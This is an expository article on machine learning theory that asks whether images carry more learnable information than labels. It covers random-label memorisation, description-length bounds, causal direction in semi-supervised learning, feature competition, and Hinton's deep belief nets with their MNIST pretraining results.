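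What a network has to predict also affects how much it learns, even when the data stay the same. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written with either the moves or the final board first. Predicting the moves from the final board is harder than working out the board from the moves, which is routine. Putting the board first gave a higher loss but also a higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, the networks trained on board-first games did as well as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Finzi and colleagues warn that higher epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task, because the extra structure may be irrelevant to it.

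### How much do networks absorb from images?

Finzi and colleagues compared web text, chess games and small greyscale images from the CIFAR-5M dataset, using about five billion symbols of each. Text had the highest epiplexity and the images had the lowest, although the images contained the most information in total. More than 99% of the images' information was random, such as the exact values of individual pixels.

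Even so, less than 1% of an image can be more than a label. A rough figure for colour images comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and its amount of training data. From such a law, Finzi and colleagues derived the epiplexity of a dataset when computing power is plentiful:

S = β / (1 − β) · D₀^β · D^(1−β)

Here D is the number of values in the dataset, and β and D₀ describe how quickly the loss falls as the data increase. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, the reported values are β = 0.399 and D₀ = 1.95 million. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so D is 154 million. The formula gives about 17.9 million in units of natural logarithms, which equals 26 million bits. This averages about 500 bits per image.

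This estimate could be quite inaccurate, because the law was not fitted to CIFAR-10 and relies on the area under the loss curve. That area was typically several times larger than the result Finzi and colleagues got from a stricter method, in which a student network learns from samples generated by a teacher network. The figures for CIFAR-10 are as follows.

| Quantity | Bits per image | Bits for 50,000 images |
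|---|---|---|
| Raw size | 24,576 | 1.2 billion |
| Entropy, at most | 7,680 | 384 million |
| Redundancy, at least | 16,896 | 845 million |
| Absorbed from the images, rough estimate | 500 | 26 million |
| Label, at most | 3.32 | 166,000 |
| Absorbed from the labels, at most | 0.9 | 45,300 |

Hinton's second premise still holds by this count, but by a much smaller margin. Even if the estimate of absorbed information is ten times too high, a network still learns about 50 bits from an image and less than one from its label. The ratio of 5,000 suggested by redundancy greatly overstates the advantage, because about 97% of the redundancy repeats the same information.

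The advantage also shrinks as the dataset grows. According to the formula, ten times as many images supply only four times as many bits. For 1.2 million images, the size of the ImageNet challenge set, the formula gives about 145 bits per image at this small resolution, while a label supplies up to 10. The images total about 174 million bits, or about three for each of AlexNet's 60 million parameters. By Hinton's original way of counting, images but not labels could therefore supply just about enough bits for a network of that size. Whether a network needs that many bits is a separate question.

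### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested the link between parameters and generalisation directly. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one, so that the labels had no connection with the images, and trained ordinary networks without changing any settings. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a few times longer than with the true ones. Zhang and colleagues had expected it to fail or at least to slow down a great deal.

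The table compares four of their networks, all trained without augmentation or any other measure against overfitting. The two plain networks have no convolutions, and every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. All four networks reached at least 99.3% accuracy on their training images, both with true labels and with random ones.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy after true labels | Test accuracy after random labels |
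|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 10.48% |
| Plain, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 10.61% |

Inception had ten parameters for every bit in the labels. This was enough to memorise all 50,000 labels individually, and it did so when the labels were random. When trained on the true labels, the same network classified about 86% of new images correctly. Both cases had the same number of parameters and label bits, so comparing these numbers cannot show whether a network has learned or memorised.

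The table also supports this point. The plain network with three hidden layers had slightly more parameters than Inception and learned from the same labels, but its accuracy was 33 percentage points lower. The gap came from the architecture and could not have been predicted from the parameter counts.

Zhang and colleagues found that the large networks kept most of their ability to generalise without the usual measures against overfitting. Random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, which had also helped AlexNet, together raised Inception's accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. When the researchers made only some of the labels random, the networks still fitted every training label, but their test error rose gradually with the share of random labels, because they still learned from the true labels while memorising the false ones.

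The result also holds on the larger ImageNet dataset, where a bigger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on more than a million random labels in 1,000 classes, so it stored roughly 11 million bits of arbitrary answers. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that comes to 103,072 parameters, far fewer than any network in the table has.

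*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) shows why the random labels rule out one traditional explanation of generalisation, that a large network can in practice represent only simple functions, however many parameters it has. A learner restricted to simple functions would have failed to fit those labels, leaving its training error high. The networks had low training error, so they can represent very complicated functions. An explanation based on simplicity therefore has to be about the function that training finds, not the range of functions the network could represent.

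### A short description instead of few parameters

Hinton and van Camp already made that kind of appeal in their 1993 paper. They wanted the trained weights to contain little information, a condition that a network can meet with any number of weights. A standard argument from learning theory shows why this condition is enough.

Suppose Alice and Bob agree on a codeword for every possible network before they see any training examples. By Kraft's inequality, at most 2ᴸ networks have codewords of L bits or fewer. A network that is wrong on a fraction ε of new images has a chance of (1 − ε)ᴺ of getting N training images right by luck, and this is at most e^(−εN). The chance that any of the 2ᴸ networks is this bad and still fits all the training images is therefore at most 2ᴸ · e^(−εN). Setting this to 1% and solving for ε gives a limit that holds with 99% confidence for every network that has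 a codeword of L bits or fewer and fits all N examples:

error rate on new images ≤ (0.693 L + 4.6) / N

The number of parameters does not appear in the formula. For MNIST, N = 60,000. If a network fits all the labels and has a codeword of 4,100 bits, its error rate on new digits is at most 4.7%. If its codeword takes 199,000 bits, as many as the labels themselves, the formula gives a limit of 230%, which guarantees nothing.

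Random labels force a network into the second situation. Blier and Ollivier prove that, when labels are random, there is less than one chance in a thousand that any code can save more than 11 bits on the whole set. A network that has memorised the random CIFAR-10 labels is itself a code for them, because Bob can run it on his images to recover the labels. So its description must take about 166,000 bits, however Alice compresses the weights. With the true labels, the prequential code delivers both the labels and a trained network in 45,300 bits. Networks of the same size can therefore hold very different amounts of information, depending on what they were trained on.

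Blier and Ollivier also tried Hinton and van Camp's own method, in which training minimises the total number of bits needed to encode the weights and the labels. In a small network trained on MNIST with true labels, about half of the total description length was information in the weights. With random labels, the information in the weights went to zero and the network did no better than guessing, because memorising the answers would have taken as many bits as it saved. However, the method compressed labels poorly, needing 89,000 bits for CIFAR-10, about twice as many as the prequential code.

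The counting argument requires a codeword for the network alone, but the prequential message mixes the network with the labels. For several years, the claim that the message "contains" a description of the network was based on intuition. Finzi and colleagues point out that subtracting one code length from the other does not prove it, because neither is known to be the shortest possible. In October 2026, *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* proved a rigorous version: the description length of the trained parameters is at most the regret. The regret is the number of extra bits that the prequential code uses compared with coding by a good network chosen in hindsight, much like the area in the worked example. For this limit to hold, the code for the parameters has to be based on the training method and the training images, so that the networks this method tends to produce get short codewords.

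This reply is partly circular. A prequential message is short only if the network predicts the next labels well at each stage of training, and that is already generalisation. The experiments show that training on real labels leads to networks with short descriptions, but not why gradient descent finds such networks when it could just as easily memorise the answers.

### What remains of the third premise

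A network can generalise even when it has more parameters than the labels supply bits. AlexNet had five parameters per label bit and the small Inception network had ten, and both generalised from random starting weights. The 1994 claim by Hinton and colleagues that labels severely limit the number of free parameters therefore does not hold for networks like these. The same reasoning weakens Hinton's calculation about the brain, because a child needs enough bits to specify what it learns, and nobody knows how many that is.

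The premise holds as a rule about information, because labels cannot on average put more bits into a network than they contain. They therefore limit the complexity of the function it can learn from them. The limit matters most when labels are scarce. Suppose a good digit classifier takes about 4,000 bits to describe, which is close to Blier and Ollivier's upper limit. A hundred labels supply only 332 bits, so most of the description would have to come from elsewhere, such as unlabelled images or the design of the network. The full set of 60,000 labels supplies nearly fifty times what is needed, so a shortage of bits is no longer a reason to learn from the images first.

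The choice of network design shows how much difference a few bits can make. Picking one architecture from a list of a million takes only 20 bits. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, choosing between a plain network and a convolutional one changed accuracy by 33 percentage points. The 500 or so bits that a network learns from an image may help just as much in naming what the image shows, or they may not help at all, depending on what they describe.

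## Do the extra bits in an image help to name what it shows?

A network could learn 500 bits from every image and still learn nothing about the labels. This would happen if the label were unrelated to the hidden causes of the image, which is the worst case Dayan and Hinton described, or if it were Hinton's parity label. The argument for learning to generate first therefore depends on the fourth premise, that the causes of an image also explain its label.

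### Labels that images cannot teach

In a variant of parity, unlabelled pictures can be no help at all in learning the labels. Suppose someone secretly chooses a subset of the 25 pixels in the five-by-five pictures, and labels each picture by whether the number of inked pixels in that subset is even. There are 2²⁵ subsets, so a learner needs 25 bits to identify the right one. A million unlabelled pictures supply none of these bits, and neither does a perfect generative model, because the probability of each picture is the same whichever subset the person chose. 25 labelled pictures, each with a different single pixel inked, would identify the subset, at one bit per label.

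*On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with continuous numbers. The input x is a list of independent values from a standard bell curve, and the label depends on z = Ax, where A is an unknown table of weights. The distribution of x is the same for every A, so unlabelled inputs give a learner no information about A, however many it sees, and pretraining on them cannot help.

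### Does the label cause the image?

In both examples the label is computed from the input. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues argued in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) that the direction of cause and effect between input and label determines whether unlabelled inputs are useful. They assumed that the distribution of a cause contains no information about the mechanism that produces its effect.

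If the input causes the label, p(input) describes the cause and p(label | input) describes the mechanism. More unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of p(input) but not of p(label | input). Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of predicting from a DNA sequence how a cell will splice a gene. The splicing machinery works in much the same way whatever sequence it receives, so on their account we learn nothing about how it works from collecting more sequences alone.

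Handwriting goes in the other direction. A person intends to write a seven, the intention produces a movement of the hand, and the movement produces the image. The distribution of images is then a mixture of the ten digit classes:

p(image) = Σ p(image | label) · p(label)

A learner who knows the mixture of images well may be able to work out the classes that make it up, but the classes might overlap too much to separate.

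Schölkopf and colleagues tested the idea by sorting published results by the likely direction of cause and effect, without proving theorems or running new experiments. In one set of regression problems, where the target is a number instead of a class, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven datasets in which the target causes some of the inputs (p = 0.0156, the lowest value their two-sided test can give for seven datasets). On nine datasets in which the inputs cause the target, there was usually little improvement (p = 0.65). Two collections of classification problems showed the same pattern, but the researchers sorted those datasets by their own judgement and counted only four as causal. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar results for language processing. *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025) adds that extra examples of the cause may even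 slow learning.

Unlabelled photographs can help a model learn to name what they show, even though the people who label photographs usually see only the image, so the image causes the label. This causal direction seems to be a problem for Hinton, but it would make unlabelled photographs useless only if the labelling rule were independent of how the images are distributed. Annotators learned what cows look like in a world that contains cows, so their rule follows the natural groups among the images, unlike the secret parity rule. Whether unlabelled images help depends on how well the labelling rule fits the structure of the inputs, and the direction of cause and effect is only a guide to that.

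### Ten clusters and 22 bits

In the best case for Hinton, a generative model sorts the MNIST images into ten clean, unnamed clusters, one for each digit. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to assign ten names to ten clusters, so the labels have to supply only log₂(10!) = 21.8 bits. The first label supplies 3.32 bits. A label from a second cluster supplies 3.17, because one name is already taken, and so on down to 1 bit for the ninth, which leaves only one name for the tenth.

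So nine labels are enough if the learner can choose which images to have labelled. If the images are picked at random, it takes about 19 labels on average to cover nine different clusters. If a digit classifier takes about 4,000 bits to describe, as in the previous section, nearly all of those bits came from the images.

Having too many clusters does little harm. If the model separates sevens with a crossbar from sevens without one, it just needs a label for each group. Having too few is worse, because if one cluster mixes fours with nines, any label for it will be wrong for some of its images.

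Ge and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. They considered K equally common clusters of inputs with d numbers each, and a yes-or-no label that depends, with some noise, on the cluster. A learner finds the clusters from m unlabelled inputs and then uses n labelled ones. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the guaranteed limits on its error, beyond the error that no learner can avoid, are:

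| Method | Limit on the extra error |
|---|---|
| Clusters first, then labels | √(dK/m) + √(K/n) |
| Labels only | √(dK/n) |

For ten clusters of MNIST-sized images, K is 10 and dK is 7,840, so having unlimited unlabelled images reduces the number of labels needed for the same guarantee by a factor of 784.

This comparison overstates the benefit of pretraining. The theorem requires the centres of any two clusters to be at least 100√(d ln K) apart, which is about 4,250 for images of this size, while a typical image is about 28 from the centre of its own cluster. With clusters that far apart, a learner could do nearly as well without pretraining by giving each new image the label of the nearest labelled one. The factor of 784 is an improvement over a standard guarantee for direct training, and labels alone can do better than that guarantee.

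The theorem also gives pretraining no advantage when every image has a label. If m equals n, the term √(dK/m) alone is as large as the whole limit for training on labels only. The result therefore supports Hinton's first reason for learning from images, that unlabelled ones are plentiful, but not his claim that learning to generate images first helps even when the whole collection is labelled.

A second theorem by Ge and colleagues replaces separate clusters with r hidden factors. Each input is a weighted sum of these factors plus noise, and the target is a weighted sum of the same factors. With d pixels, m unlabelled images and n labelled images, the error scales as d/m + r/n with pretraining and as d/n without it. For 784 pixels and 20 factors, plentiful unlabelled images reduce the labels needed by a factor of about 39. But the number of unlabelled images needed grows steeply if one factor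 has only a weak effect on the pixels. In the theorem's formula, halving the strength of the weakest factor can multiply that number by 16.

### A nuisance with a hundred times the variance

A network with limited capacity can lose the information that identifies the class if that information accounts for little of the variation in the image. Suppose that an image consists of two numbers. The first is brightness, which depends on the weather, is unrelated to the animal, and has a variance of 100. The second is shape, which is close to +1 for cows and −1 for horses, so its variance is about 1.

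An autoencoder whose code can hold only one number must keep either brightness or shape. Its average squared error is 1 if it keeps brightness and 100 if it keeps shape, so it keeps brightness, which accounts for 99% of the variance. A classifier given only this code names the animal correctly half the time, whether it trains on ten labels or ten million. A classifier trained directly on both numbers needs only a few labels. If a camera records brightness to the nearest whole number, brightness has an entropy of about 5.4 bits and the animal has 1 bit, so 84% of the information in the image is useless for naming the animal.

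The failure depends on how training scores the model. Squared error depends on units, so the autoencoder would keep shape instead if the shape number were multiplied by 20. A model trained to maximise p(image) does not depend on units in this way. If it can use two bell curves of any width, it will place one near +1 and the other near −1, because shape has two clear groups and brightness has none. It will then separate cows from horses without labels. The example is therefore stronger evidence against reconstruction through a narrow code than against generative learning in general, although any real network has limited capacity and may still use it for the wrong features.

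Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, worked out exactly how well a two-stage learner of this type performs. It first applies principal components analysis to unlabelled data in which one direction has more variance than the rest. It then fits a linear rule to the labelled data, using only the leading directions. Suppose that it has unlimited unlabelled data from the same source and keeps one direction. Their formulas then give a remaining error, which no number of labels can remove, proportional to

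1 − r²

where r is the cosine of the angle between the direction of greatest variance and the direction on which the label depends. If the two coincide, r is 1 and nothing is lost. In the brightness example r is 0, and everything is lost.

The first stage also needs a minimum number of unlabelled examples. If the main direction has λ times the variance of the others and each example has p numbers, a learner can learn essentially nothing about the main direction from fewer than about p/(λ − 1)² examples. For 784 pixels and λ = 1.5, this is 3,136 images. When the label does depend on the main direction, Njaradi and colleagues find a broad range of dataset sizes in which one more unlabelled example reduces the error more than one more labelled example. A learner with plenty of labels does best when it keeps nearly all the directions, which also protects it from a nuisance.

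### How can a learner tell signal from nuisance?

One way to remove a known nuisance is to make it impossible to reconstruct. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, analysed linear networks that receive a randomly altered copy of an image and try to restore the original. If the alterations include large random changes in brightness, the copy no longer shows how bright the original was, and the network gains little by keeping that feature. With no other alterations, their condition for the network to drop the nuisance becomes

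α² > (variance of nuisance / variance of class feature) − 1

where α is the size of the added changes relative to the natural ones. In the brightness example the right-hand side is 99, so the added changes must be about ten times as large as the natural variation. Below this level, even unlimited unlabelled images do not help. A supervised learner, by contrast, overcomes the nuisance simply by seeing more labelled examples, since brightness varies among images with the same label.

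The condition is far weaker for a network trained to give two altered copies of an image the same code. In this example, any amount of added brightness variation is then enough, given unlimited images. With either method, however, a person has to know in advance that brightness is irrelevant, and that knowledge is not in the images.

Sequences of images can replace some of this knowledge. In *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance*, Mikulasch and Zenke (2026) prove that a network can recover a changing signal by predicting learned codes instead of pixels, provided that the nuisance is private to each observation. Their simulations mixed a signal of 5 to 20 numbers with 15 nuisance numbers, and the best two versions of the method recovered at least 98% of the signal's variance on average. A background that stays the same from one frame to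 the next, such as the grass behind a cow, does not meet the proof's condition because it is as predictable as the cow.

As in the brightness example, a few directions account for most of the variance in real photographs. In *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) found that 5 of the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10 account for 90% of the variance. But they also found that information about the label is spread over nearly all the directions, and that those with the most variance are usually the most informative. In another test, they filtered ImageNet photographs until only a band of fine detail remained and people could no longer recognise anything. Networks trained on these images still reached about 65% accuracy.

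*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) reports the opposite ranking, in which the highest-variance part of the image is the least useful for recognition. The difference may come from how the two studies divided the images. Ramesh and colleagues compared groups with equal numbers of directions, whereas dividing by share of the variance could put five directions in one group and three thousand in another. In both studies, the low-variance part contains useful information, which a network loses if it models only the highest-variance patterns.

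In one particle physics study, the extra bits did not help on their own. *Pre-Training for Simulation-Based Science* (2026) tested ways of pretraining networks on jets, the sprays of particles that high-energy collisions produce. Pretraining with flow matching alone, a generative method related to diffusion, did not improve later classification. Pretraining on class labels worked best at every model size when enough labelled data were available. Flow matching did improve classification when the researchers combined it with labels or with another self-supervised task, so it taught the networks something useful, but alone it did not produce features that the classifier could easily use.

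### Vapnik's advice

Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, objected to modelling the inputs first. In *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* (1999), he advised anyone with limited information to "try to avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step". By this advice, a learner that only needs to tell two classes apart should look for the boundary directly instead of estimating the distribution of each class.

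His example has two classes of inputs with n numbers each, and each class follows its own bell curve. A learner must estimate two averages and two tables of variances and covariances to describe both distributions, which comes to 617,008 numbers for n = 784. The curved boundary between the classes has half as many coefficients, and the straight boundary used in practice has only 784. Calculating the curved boundary from the distributions also requires inverting the two tables, which can magnify small errors.

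Vapnik gives another example in which maximising the probability of the data fails altogether. The model is a mixture of two bell curves, one fixed and one with an adjustable centre and width. If the learner centres the adjustable curve on a single training example and keeps narrowing it, the probability density of the training data rises without limit, even though the model has learned nothing about the other examples.

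In his 2006 report, Hinton criticised the approach associated with Vapnik. He called the strategy behind support vector machines, Vapnik's best-known method, "denial", because they use a fixed recipe for features and so avoid the problem of learning them. A straight boundary needs few coefficients, but it separates cows from horses poorly in the space of raw pixels. Somebody has to find better features first, and Vapnik's count does not include that work.

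The two positions conflict less when most images have no labels. Vapnik's principle concerns how best to use limited information, and a million unlabelled photographs add information that a purely direct method cannot use. When every image has a label, both methods can use the same examples, so the objection applies fully.

### Do features compete for the label's bits?

Training on labels alone has a weakness of its own, because a network may discard features that it would need for another task. Song, Stewart and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limits of Learning Representations with Label-Based Supervision*, tried to turn this into a limit on what labels can teach. They defined the learning signal for a new feature as the information it adds about the label Y, given the features that the network already has:

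signal(fₖ) = I(Y; fₖ | f₁, …, fₖ₋₁)

When these signals are added up, each feature counts only for what the earlier ones left unexplained. The total is therefore the information that all the features together provide about the label, which cannot exceed the label's entropy:

Σ signal(fᵢ) = I(Y; f₁, …, fₖ) ≤ H(Y)

Suppose that horns and body shape each distinguish cows from horses perfectly. Once a network has learned to detect horns, it has all of the label's one bit of information, and the label provides no signal for learning body shape. A ten-class label carries at most 3.32 bits, so with 100 features the average signal is at most 0.033 bits per feature. Song and colleagues called this effect "feature competition" and argued that a larger dataset does not remove it.

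One experiment tested the idea on images of two MNIST digits side by side. A network learned to name the left-hand digit, and a linear classifier then learned to name the right-hand digit from the network's frozen features. In some versions, noise replaced the left-hand digit part of the time, and the right-hand digit was made to match the left-hand digit's label. If the two always match and noise replaces the left-hand digit half the time, the right-hand digit has a signal of 1.66 bits. Across many such settings, the signal had a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy on the right-hand digit.

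In the main comparison, Song and colleagues used two clean digits chosen independently, so the right-hand digit gave no information about the left-hand one. They compared the classifier with an autoencoder and two generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN consists of a generator that produces images and a discriminator that is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The table shows how accurately the right-hand digit could be identified from each network's features before and after its first stage of training.

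| First stage of training | Untrained features | Trained features |
|---|---|---|
| Name the left-hand digit | 84.31% | 67.93% |
| Autoencoder | 82.18% | 89.95% |
| GAN | 82.27% | 90.38% |
| Wasserstein GAN, a variant | 84.97% | 91.37% |

Training on the left-hand labels made the features worse than random ones, while all three generative methods improved them. The result for GANs is surprising because a discriminator also learns from a one-bit label, "real" or "generated". Song and colleagues explain that the generator keeps changing the task. Once it has matched the real images on every feature the discriminator uses, those features no longer help tell the images apart, and the full bit is available for learning a new one. This works only while the generator keeps matching the discriminator's features. Otherwise, they compete for the bit again.

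The task is very artificial, and it favours the generative methods. The right-hand digit is irrelevant to the first task, so training on that task rewards a network for discarding it. But the digit takes up half of the image and is as prominent as the other half, so an autoencoder has to represent it to reconstruct the image well. If it had been a faint grey digit beside a bright one, the autoencoder might have dropped it too, as in the brightness example. The test also measures how well features transfer to a different label, whereas Hinton's fourth premise concerns the label that the network will eventually have to predict. Song and colleagues did not test whether generating first helps a network predict that label.

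The bound is also weaker than it looks, because it limits only the signal per example. Over 60,000 labels, 0.033 bits per label adds up to about 2,000 bits. The bound also doesn't limit how many features a network may need to predict a label. For example, the parity of 25 pixels is a one-bit label, but a network needs all 25 pixels to predict it. If the pixels are independent coin tosses, the first 24 give no information about the label until the last is known, and all 25 together determine it.

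Competition between features does occur in less extreme settings. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on images of coloured, textured shapes. When colour and shape predicted the label equally well, the networks mainly represented colour, and shape sometimes became harder to read from their features than before training. Irrelevant features also became weaker but remained detectable above chance. In some cases, an easy feature that predicted the label only weakly suppressed a harder but more reliable one. So information about the label cannot be the only thing that decides which features a network learns, as Song and colleagues had assumed.

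Song and colleagues themselves noted in 2017 that networks trained on labels still produced the best features for transfer to new tasks. An ImageNet label has only ten bits, but telling a thousand classes apart takes many different features, most of them more relevant to the label than the right-hand digit was.

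## Did learning to generate first help early neural networks?

In 2006, the best available evidence suggested that learning to generate first helped. Hinton's group trained networks to generate handwritten digits before training them to name the digits, and these networks made fewer errors than comparable ones trained on labels alone. In 2012, AlexNet won the ImageNet competition without learning to generate anything, and image recognition researchers largely dropped the generative stage.

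### One layer of features

The 2006 method builds a deep network out of restricted Boltzmann machines, or RBMs. An RBM has one layer of pixels, vᵢ, and one layer of feature detectors, hⱼ, and each of these units is either on (1) or off (0). A weight wᵢⱼ connects every pixel with every feature and works in both directions. The restriction is that no connections exist within a layer. Every combination of pixels and features has an energy,

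E(v, h) = −Σ aᵢvᵢ − Σ bⱼhⱼ − Σ vᵢhⱼwᵢⱼ

where aᵢ and bⱼ are biases, and its probability is proportional to e^(−E). A positive weight therefore makes it more likely that its pixel and its feature are on together. Adding up the probabilities of all the feature combinations that can accompany an image gives p(image).

Given an image, the probability that a feature is on is

p(hⱼ = 1 | v) = σ(bⱼ + Σ vᵢwᵢⱼ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

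The other features do not appear in this formula, so the network can compute all the features at once. Most models with hidden causes cannot do this. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a house that jumps, either because of an earthquake or because a truck has hit it. The two causes are unrelated, but once someone has felt the jump, learning that there was an earthquake makes the truck much less likely. A network with hundreds of such causes has to consider all the others when working out any one of them.

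Training should raise the probability of the training images. For each weight, the gradient is a difference between two averages:

∂ log p(v) / ∂wᵢⱼ = ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩model

The first is how often pixel i and feature j are on together when real images drive the features. The second is how often they are on together in images that the RBM generates itself. The second average is the hard one, because an RBM with 784 pixels and 500 features has 2¹²⁸⁴ possible states. Hinton's shortcut, contrastive divergence, uses a single round of reconstruction:

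1. Take a training image and turn each feature on with the probability given above.
2. Use these features to reconstruct the image.
3. Compute the features again from the reconstruction.
4. Change each weight by Δwᵢⱼ = ε(⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩recon), where ε is a small learning rate.

Suppose a pixel and a feature are on together in 30 of 100 training images but in only 22 of the reconstructions. The difference is 0.08, so with a learning rate of 0.1, the weight between them rises by 0.008. Over many updates, real images become more probable and the faulty reconstructions less probable. The rule only approximates the true gradient, but it is fast and uses no labels.

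Hinton found good features for MNIST by making 100 passes through 50,000 images. Many of the features detected pieces of pen strokes. Three captured the fact that no two inked pixels can be more than 20 rows apart, which follows from how the makers of MNIST scaled the digits. This fact helps predict the pixels of any digit, but it doesn't help tell a four from a nine.

### Stacking the layers

A single layer of features is a poor model of images, so the method adds more layers. Once the first RBM is trained, its feature activities on the training images become the training data for a second RBM, and the second does the same for a third. Hinton used layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 features. He kept the new features binary during training to limit how much information they could pass on.

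The reason why stacking works is visible in the formula for the probability of an image:

p(image) = Σₕ p(image | h) · p(h)

The first RBM learns both factors but models the second, the pattern of feature activities, only moderately well. The next RBM keeps p(image | h) and replaces p(h) with a better model. Hinton and colleagues proved that each added layer raises a lower bound on the log-probability of the training data, provided that no layer is smaller than the one below it and the new weights start from the right values. The guarantee does not hold under contrastive divergence, which is only approximate, and it does not cover how well the network classifies images.

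The finished stack is a deep belief net. Its top two layers keep their two-way connections and act as a memory that settles into familiar patterns. The lower layers then turn such a pattern into an image in a single downward pass.

### Two kinds of fine-tuning

The simpler way to finish training is to add ten label units on top and apply backpropagation, with a learning rate so small that the features change only a little. In *Learning multiple layers of representation*, Hinton considered it a great advantage that this training uses the labels only to adjust existing features.

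The other way keeps the network generative. The top RBM learns from 510 numbers per image, namely the 500 features below it and ten label units, so the network models images and labels together. Fine-tuning then uses a version of the wake-sleep algorithm, which gives the network separate upward and downward weights. In the wake phase, a real image drives the upward weights, and each downward weight changes so as to reproduce the activity in the layer below:

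Δgₖⱼ = ε sₖ(sⱼ − pⱼ)

Here unit k is in the layer above unit j, s is 1 if a unit is on and 0 if it is off, and pⱼ is the probability, computed using the downward weights, that unit j is on. In the sleep phase, the network generates an image from the top down. The features that produced this image are known exactly, so they can serve as targets for the upward weights, which follow a rule of the same form.

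The plain algorithm starts each sleep phase from a pattern that the network generates, which would take too long with a two-way memory at the top. The contrastive version starts from a real image and its label, runs the top two layers for a few steps, and then passes the result down through the lower layers. To classify a new image, the network tries each of the ten labels and picks the one that best fits the features.

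This second stage matters a great deal for a generative model. After the layer-by-layer stage alone, the network misclassified 2.49% of the test digits, and wake-sleep reduced this to 1.25%. Training took about a week. Hinton and colleagues explained the benefit by the number of bits in the training signal. A network trained on labels is usually at risk of overfitting, so revising its early layers may do more harm than good. Revising them helps a network that learns to generate images, because each image supplies so many constraints that the main risk is underfitting.

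### The results on MNIST

Hinton's experiments used a version of the task in which the network has no built-in information about the geometry of images. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not affect the results. This version also excludes training on shifted or distorted copies of the training images.

| Method | Errors on test digits |
|---|---|
| The same large network, backpropagation without pretraining | 2.27% |
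| Best published backpropagation | about 1.6% |
| Support vector machine | 1.4% |
| Generative model of images and labels | 1.25% |
| Pretraining, then backpropagation (average of three networks) | 1.12% |
| Generative model, then wake-sleep and backpropagation together | 0.97% |

Pretraining reduced the error to 1.12%, removing between a quarter and a third of the errors made by the best published networks without it. Other researchers had already reached about 1.6% with backpropagation alone, and the deep belief net paper lists two smaller networks at 1.51% and 1.53%. Those networks had a carefully chosen size and some protection against overfitting. Pretraining appears to halve the error when the comparison is with a network at 2.27%, but that network is a weak baseline. It had the size that suited pretraining, and Hinton stopped its training at a level of training loss taken from the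 pretrained networks. By then it made no errors on the training set, and its average loss on test images was three times theirs.

The smaller gaps in the table are less certain. The generative model misclassified only 15 fewer of the 10,000 test digits than the support vector machine. When Hinton and colleagues left the generative network running for six more weeks to check that it had finished learning, its error rate varied between 1.12% and 1.31%.

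Because every pretraining image had a label, the result supports the strong form of Hinton's conclusion, at least for this kind of network on this task.

The purely generative network also gives the most direct evidence that images constrain a network more than labels do. Its error on the training digits was about the same as on the test digits, so it hardly overfitted. The network trained on labels alone made no errors on the training digits but 227 on the test digits. However, Hinton also pointed out that a generative model uses much of its capacity on things that do not distinguish one digit from another, such as the slant and thickness of the strokes, and so "wastes a lot of the discriminative capacity".

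He therefore combined the two methods. After wake-sleep, he continued training on a weighted average of the wake-sleep and backpropagation gradients, gradually increasing the weight on backpropagation until the error on held-out digits stopped falling. This gave the 0.97% error rate, a record for this version of the task. The best result came from first learning to generate digits, then learning to generate and classify them at the same time.

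### Does pretraining add a constraint or a better start?

Hinton's 2009 tutorial gave two explanations for the success of pretraining. The first is that pretraining prevents overfitting, because most of the information in the weights comes from the images. The second is that it helps optimisation, because backpropagation starts from sensible features and only has to search nearby. Only the first explanation depends on how many bits an image carries.

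Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) tried to separate them in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* They trained networks with one to five hidden layers on MNIST, with and without pretraining, and chose the best settings for each group. They then repeated the training from up to 400 random starting points. For pretraining they used either RBMs or denoising autoencoders, which learn to restore an image after some of its pixels have been blanked out. The two methods gave similar results.

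Pretraining might help simply by making the starting weights a better size. To test this, Erhan and colleagues replaced each layer's pretrained weights with random ones, drawn so that each value occurred as often as it had in the pretrained layer. This keeps the sizes but destroys any information about images stored in the weights. The table gives the average test error and its standard deviation across starting points.

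| Starting weights | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Usual random values | 1.81 ± 0.07% | 1.77 ± 0.10% |
| Random values with the pretrained sizes | 1.94 ± 0.09% | 1.69 ± 0.11% |
| Pretrained | 1.41 ± 0.07% | 1.37 ± 0.09% |

Size alone made little difference. Pretraining lowered the error by 0.4 percentage points, or 40 test digits, which is close to the gap between the pretrained networks and the best published backpropagation result in 2006. That reduction is a fairer estimate of the benefit than the drop from 2.27%. The benefit grew with depth. The error of pretrained networks kept falling up to four hidden layers, whereas without pretraining it rose beyond two, and networks with five could not be trained.

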